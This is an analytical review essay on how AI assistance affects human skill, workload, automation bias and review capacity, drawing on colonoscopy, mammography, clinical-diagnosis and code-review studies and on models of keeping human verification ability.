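In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if nobody removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

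In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly use AI assistance perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

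The trial randomised the days on which doctors used AI, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never had it. Something else that changed that winter could therefore explain the fall.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, some of which replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload probably rose less than these figures imply.

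A change in the patients could matter more, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than before AI was introduced. Something may have lowered detection in every examination that winter, or the doctors may have become less attentive, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without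 it.

The fall may also not have involved the most dangerous growths. Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors may have been reallocating their skill. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practise spotting less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or on judging which growths matter. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals didn't maintain the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and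 that the field now needed proper trials.

In *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, Reiss reports that Osmani also doubted that doctors could truly lose skill within three months. That doubt is reasonable, since the doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. A loss of effort is more plausible. Doctors who are used to seeing marks on the screen may search less carefully without them, which would be closer to complacency than to skill degradation. If so, their performance should recover after some time without the AI.

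A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) that looked 5 mm or larger:

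| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no sign of learning or deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while those doctors were still using AI on other days.

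For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size among these doctors. But the AI hadn't detectably improved their results, so they had little reason to depend on it. The trial also would not have detected a loss confined to growths under 5 mm.

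Other studies don't settle which doctors are most at risk. In a Danish trial of the same product, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experts with AI found adenomas in 59.9% of patients, compared with 47.3% for experts without it, while less experienced doctors had no significant gain. The Norwegian pattern was the reverse. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found that unassisted detection held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors can improve a great deal in three years, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

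### Skills that people have yet to learn

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire some of the skills that experienced colleagues could lose. The evidence is mixed here too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

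School mathematics provides stronger evidence of harm. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) summarises a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, but then did 17% worse on their own than students who had never had it.

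The colonoscopy and mathematics results may differ because the AI leaves people different work to do. A trainee doctor with AI still steers the camera, looks at each growth the AI marks and decides whether it is real. A student who asks GPT-4 for the solution can skip the reasoning that the exercise was meant to teach.

### Workload: mammography in Sweden

Breast cancer screening is one of the few uses of AI for which a large randomised trial has measured both the work done and the outcome for patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a process in which software called Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the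 software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the readings and the cancers found in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening:

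| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Extra detection isn't always a benefit, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an important check. The AI group had 12% fewer of these per woman screened, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial suggests that screening with AI is unlikely to miss many more cancers that matter and may miss fewer.

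These reports measure the number of readings, not mental workload. Most mammograms that lost their second reader were ones the software rated low risk, so difficult cases make up a larger share of the remaining work. Mental effort could therefore fall by less than 44%, and each hour of reading might even become more tiring. Researchers could test this with the NASA-TLX or a secondary task.

MASAI saved work by using AI to decide how many people should look at each image. Giving radiologists an AI second opinion on every image can improve detection without saving any readings. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which radiologists with AI found 13.8% more cancers than those without it. An organisation that wants to reduce workload has to remove some human readings, and the remaining reader then matters more.

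### Automation bias: deliberately wrong advice

Because a trial of a good AI system contains few errors, some researchers insert wrong advice on purpose.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received advice without errors, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and they were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources.

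Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Half of the second group's advice was correct, so their scores probably fell by more than 14 points on the cases where it was wrong. The training evidently did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped.

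An earlier experiment shows how the effect varies with experience. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
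|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones, but even the very experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. This agrees with the older finding that experts are also prone to automation bias, but they may be less prone to it.

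Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap in results includes both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. To isolate the harm, researchers would have to measure how people do on the same cases without advice. The advice was also wrong more often than it would be in a system hospitals would want to buy, and doctors may be less alert to rarer errors.

### Checking: a company that doubled its output of code

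Programmers usually have a colleague review each change to a program before it becomes part of the product. The colleague can ask questions, request corrections or approve the change. If AI writes the code, this review is the main chance for someone other than the author to catch its mistakes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. Developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

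To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

The company now had 3.1 times as many changes to review, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what people did for every 100 changes that the company used to produce:

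| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than ever, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people can read only a limited number of changes carefully and approve the rest quickly. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, but the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

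Reviewers had too much code of every kind to read closely, and this workload is a more likely problem than automation bias towards AI code in particular. Once the goal was in place, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on changes labelled as AI-written than on the same author's other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer to approve them. AI-written changes were also no less likely to get a human review.

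The code didn't become obviously worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. These results are reassuring, but developers can only reverse or fix faults that somebody notices. If people check less, recorded faults can stay level while hidden ones accumulate. He and colleagues add that these measures miss hard-to-maintain code and failures in service.

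The study also did not measure how well developers understood the code, so its results are about checking rather than situation awareness. A developer who approves a change without comment may understand it perfectly. A SAGAT-style test, with questions about what a particular part of the program does, would provide better evidence of understanding.

The evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can read the review history, is less consistent. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes written by four of five AI agents drew more comments than changes written by people, as at He's company. But projects accepted the agents' changes faster, perhaps because people gave the agents smaller tasks. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny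 when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was the opposite for changes made without AI. This is worrying because contributors with little ownership are less likely to know what a change might break.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such a trace. But the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a small number of very productive people.

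Human review is least common for changes by "fleet operators", people who run many AI agents at once. The share of their changes reviewed by a human fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference between fleet operators and others reflects who they are and how they work. Only the decline since then could be due to the agents.

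### Supervising software agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve its steps as it works, rather than review a finished change as a code reviewer does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this supervision weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what they are approving.

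This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI. It is plausible, but much of the support comes from research on earlier automation or from people's accounts of their own experience. The more direct evidence includes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that experienced developers used shortcuts to supervise coding agents, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

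Those shortcuts may be sensible. A developer who reads a one-page plan instead of 2,000 lines of code can supervise far more work, and tests do catch many errors. The shortcuts are dangerous when the agent departs from its plan or nobody wrote a test for the error. Researchers could insert errors of both kinds and count how many the developers catch, since watching developers take shortcuts doesn't give a recovery rate.

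People's reports that they check an AI's output are also weak evidence that they catch its mistakes. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, and 79% said they use AI to understand changes or to guide their review. But the students in the life-support experiment often opened the readings that contradicted their aid and accepted its wrong diagnosis anyway. A developer who asks one AI model to explain what another has written may also check the explanation instead of the code.

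The same survey found no sign that using AI for review solves the problem of too many changes. Developers who reviewed with AI may have adopted it because they already had too much to read.

The evidence on office work is even less direct. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers using generative AI reported putting less effort into analysis and more into managing and combining its output. The shift was greater among those with more confidence in the AI. The survey can't show whether their decisions became worse, because it relies on self-reports and because reducing effort is partly the purpose of the tool.

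### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's advice, as in the earlier experiment on finding cancers in breast X-rays. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, and they didn't take longer to do the task.

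However, the radiologists became less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer may make people defend it. Asking people to answer first is therefore most suitable where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice. It took the radiologists no extra time because they had to look at each X-ray anyway, but a developer who wrote a solution before reading the AI's version would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

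Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction could reject the designs that best prevent people from following wrong advice.

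Another approach is to involve people more in producing the analysis. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, asked 800 people recruited online to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 documents. They randomly assigned each participant to work with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, a finished AI analysis in a standard framework, or an empty version of that framework to fill in with the AI's help.

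People with AI prepared more thoroughly than people without it, and both versions of the framework worked better than the chatbot. The finished analysis and the one that participants directed were about equally thorough. But participants who directed the analysis asked for more kinds of help and found that the task took less effort, perhaps because they didn't have to absorb a long document all at once. This is an unusually favourable result for a designer, since keeping people involved normally gives them more work.

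It didn't make them more critical, though. Requests to verify or challenge the AI's analysis were uncommon, and participants didn't prepare any better for the risks of a proposed deal. Most participants were not professional negotiators. Ma and colleagues also tested them soon afterwards with their notes still available, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would remember more or notice an error later.

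The AI's design can remove much of the harm to learners. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. Students with this version improved even more during practice, and did about as well on the later exam as students who had never used AI.

For experienced staff, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly working with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. These proposals resemble what airlines do to keep pilots in practice, but none has yet had its own trial in the work it is recommended for. Switching off the AI also poses a risk to patients that practice in a flight simulator doesn't. If the AI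 helps doctors find adenomas, some patients examined on the practice days will leave with an adenoma that it would have caught.

### What researchers seldom measure

Output is the easiest thing to measure because organisations already record it, so there are figures for mammograms read, cancers found and changes submitted from tens of thousands of cases. Checking leaves some records, such as comments and approvals. Measuring automation bias requires an experiment, but a short one with a few dozen doctors and some invented cases is enough.

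Situation awareness and mental workload leave no such record. Aviation researchers measure both directly, but the studies of mammography and code review described here count readings and approvals, which are at best indirect signs of either.

The effect on long-term skill is the hardest to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, which covered about three months of exposure. The Norwegian trial lasted longer, but it didn't test doctors after years of use. To measure the effect, a company or hospital has to test people without AI before introducing it, keep testing them that way for years, and compare them with similar people who don't use it. The comparison group gets harder to find as more people adopt AI, and people who have used it since their first day at work have no earlier performance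 to compare with.

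## Should human performance come first when the AI does better than the person?

If an AI system makes better decisions alone than the doctor it assists, patients may do slightly worse whenever the doctor overrules it or works without it to stay in practice. A hospital that protects its doctors' role could therefore be giving its patients worse care. This is the most serious challenge to putting human performance first, and how often it arises depends on how people and AI perform together compared with either alone.

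### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure is Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

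| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The last two rows matter most here. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from the same experimenters show both patterns. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%.

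The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organisation has to choose between the person and the AI before it has the results that researchers use to identify the better one. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever got lucky, so a small part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. That can't explain why the result reverses depending on whether the person or the AI is stronger.

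These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. In the October 2026 version, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The estimate of −0.35 uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, the same pattern appears in both sets of studies, which barely overlap.

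### Clinicians with and without AI

Recent medical trials show how far AI can outperform physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore customised a version of GPT-4 to work with clinicians. It made its own assessment, compared this with the clinician's, and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first.

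In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows supporting passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own.

| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
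|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Both designs helped clinicians a great deal, but neither raised their scores above the AI's. In Everett's trial, the difference between assisted clinicians and the AI was not statistically significant. The AI's score in that trial came from only 30 responses, and it appears as 87% in the paper's results but 90% in its abstract. The 87.5% figure for CORA is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

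Everett's trial also complicates the advice to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better overall, though not significantly, and scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, and in the transcripts this appeared to influence the AI's opinion, which would make it a weaker check on theirs.

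The largest of these studies used a more recent model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a set of cases from real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. They later added a randomised study of 101 American physicians, run in April 2026. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher for including appropriate actions and leaving out inappropriate ones, with more weight on actions that could prevent or cause serious harm.

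Access to AI improved the plans, but assisted physicians still scored below the leading models alone. Many barely used the AI. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians knew things that the AI had missed.

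These studies scored written answers, not the health of patients. In the study with GPT-5.4, an automated grader counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which may disadvantage a busy physician who writes briefly. In an actual consultation, the physician also examines the patient and decides what to tell the AI.

### Why people lose some of the AI's advantage

People can improve on an AI that outperforms them only if they know when it is wrong. If they override it when it is right, they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

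Suppose that an AI chooses between two options, such as "treat" and "don't treat", and is right in a share *a* of cases. A person corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also overrules a share *w* of its right answers. The person improves the results only if:

c × (1 − a) > w × a

Here is what happens in 1,000 cases if the person corrects 60% of the errors and overrules 10% of the right answers:

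| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Share of overrides that are right | Accuracy with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 72% | 81% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 89.7% |

The same person, with the same skill, greatly helps the weakest AI but hinders the other two, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. At these rates, the person stops improving the results once the AI is right about 86% of the time. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. Someone who corrects six of them helps only if they overrule fewer than six of the 990 right answers.

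People overrule a good AI less often than a bad one, but the physicians who used CORA still overruled it too often. In 219 of their 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these. The physicians declined its answer 92 times and were right to do so only 31 times. They ended up with 141 right answers, 30 fewer than if they had always accepted CORA's. If they had always known which answer to trust, they would have got all 219 right, and overall accuracy would have been 94%, much higher than either achieved alone.

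The supporting passages, which were meant to help physicians judge CORA's advice, made both right and wrong advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. When physicians saw no support and only one side was right, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, so a lack of apparent support was a poor reason to distrust it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages at random, so physicians may have found them convincing for other reasons.

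Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves, which would also help explain the pattern in their results. In the experiments from 2020 to 2023, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference to how the person and the AI together compared with the better of the two alone.

Counting right answers can undervalue a person's contribution, though. In the middle row of the table, the person corrects 60 errors and causes 90. The overrides are still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as each new one.

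### Assigning whole cases

If people can't tell which advice to reject, an organisation can give some cases entirely to the AI and the rest entirely to a person.

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of all cases and a doctor in 85%. The AI is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 70% of unusual ones, which make up a fifth of the total, while the doctor does equally well on both. If the hospital gives the unusual cases to the doctor and the rest to the AI, 93% of decisions will be right, more than either would get right alone. This gain depends on recognising the unusual cases. If the hospital sends the doctor a random fifth instead, only 89% will be right, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI.

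The best-known evidence comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions didn't consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated its opinion as independent evidence although both had examined the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using AI.

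*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated such a division using past mammograms. Across all cases, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist, the combined system found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than a radiologist alone. The simulation assumed that radiologists would read the remaining cases as well as they had originally, but they might not, because those cases would be harder on average and a larger share would be cancers.

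The Swedish MASAI trial went only part of the way, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

There is little experimental evidence on dividing work between people and AI. In Vaccaro's 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average result was positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better, compared with the stronger of the two, when there was some division of labour (p = 0.031). That analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so the result is more a reason to run experiments than a finding to rely on.

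Dividing the cases also brings back the old problem of leftover allocation, where the person gets whatever the AI can't do. A radiologist who reads only difficult mammograms no longer sees the routine ones that maintain a sense of what is normal, and nobody checks the images the AI handles alone. An organisation can deal with the lack of checking by having people read a random sample of the AI's cases. The loss of routine practice is harder to deal with, because it affects the skill that the whole division depends on.

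### Where a person must take over or answer for the result

Of the three main positions, the one closest to the 2000 model keeps human performance first wherever a person has to take over from the AI or answer for what it does. An AI that outperforms people does not refute the model, because the model already accepts full automation where nobody needs to step in.

In medicine, human performance should usually still come first for now. Wu and colleagues found that following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. Omissions are hard to catch because an incomplete plan can look complete. A physician who has to sign such a plan needs enough knowledge and time to think of the missing test, or the signature only gives the hospital someone to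 blame and does not protect the patient.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, which supports this position, argues that researchers should measure whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, since regulators require human oversight anyway. That is the right comparison for a hospital that has to keep a physician in charge, but it can't show whether the requirement is a good one. Everett's clinicians would have passed this test easily, and the hospital would not have learned that the AI might do as well without them.

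The weak point is the phrase "answer for". If a physician has to approve each decision only because a rule requires it, and the approvals make decisions worse, then protecting the physician's performance helps satisfy the rule without benefiting the patient.

### Judging only the joint outcome

The rival position is to choose whichever arrangement gives the best results, whether or not a person takes part. According to Medical Economics, a perspective essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 said that autonomous AI would quite possibly come to provide better care than physicians who use AI, and that physicians who oversee AI might even make care worse. The essay also predicts that autonomous AI will do some clinical work by 2030, epocrates reports. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in AI. One runs a company that operates an AI clinic, and the other has invested in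 that company and in OpenAI.

Their interests don't make the argument wrong. If the AI finds a patient's cancer and the doctor dismisses the finding, the patient has gained nothing from human involvement. Without AI, a patient may also have no specialist at all. In Wu's cases, doing nothing could have caused severe harm 37% of the time, a higher rate than for any of the models tested.

A check on an AI doesn't have to be human, either. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans, and the best results came when a strong model did the final review and the models came from different companies, presumably because they made different mistakes. A weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse. The same pattern occurs with people, which suggests that the problem is giving the final decision to the weaker party, human or not.

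But the evidence doesn't yet support the essay's full claim. *AI Consilium* (2026), reviewing the trials of physicians with language models, concludes only that the combination did not automatically beat the AI alone. That falls far short of showing that physicians generally make care worse. The trials also measured joint outcomes over an hour or so, with the AI working and on cases it could handle. They leave out system outages, diseases new to the AI, and how skilled the doctors will be in ten years. Anyone judging by the joint outcome would have to count all of these. Much of the disagreement with the first position would then be about how often outages and unfamiliar diseases occur, and nobody has good figures for that.

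### Paying to keep the ability to check

The third position is that the AI may do most of the work, and perhaps should, but that it is worth giving up something now to keep people able to check that work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the most precise version of this argument.

They model an organisation that looks for errors using both human experts and an automated checker, which sometimes becomes unavailable. Expertise fades without practice or training, and both cost money. When the organisation gets a better checker, extra expertise prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. It does this even if it bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill. No one has to be complacent. With the parameters that Gan and Gan chose, the results are:

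| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, so they show only that the effect can be large. The model also shows why the positions really do conflict. Over a long period that includes the failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst, so judged by the total it is right to let its expertise lapse. But during the failures it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. People who want a guaranteed minimum at all times will object to that even if the average is excellent.

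In the model, guaranteeing that the organisation with the best checker can detect at least half of all errors during any failure raises its costs by about 15%. Its total costs are still less than half those of the organisation with the worst checker. If something similar held in practice, a hospital could get most of the benefit of a better AI while spending a fraction of that benefit on keeping its doctors competent.

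The organisation has to train people before the checker fails, because retraining them afterwards won't improve the decisions they make before it takes effect. Suppose experts lose 10% of their ability in each period and new training has no effect until four periods after a failure. To have enough ability in the last period before the training takes effect, the organisation has to start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum.

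Some industries already have rules of this kind. To stay active, an American reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. These rules count hours and landings, whereas Gan and Gan would set the minimum by what people can detect, and test it by planting known errors among sound cases. Planted cases also avoid the main objection to having doctors practise with the AI switched off, since no patient's care depends on them.

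The score for such a test comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

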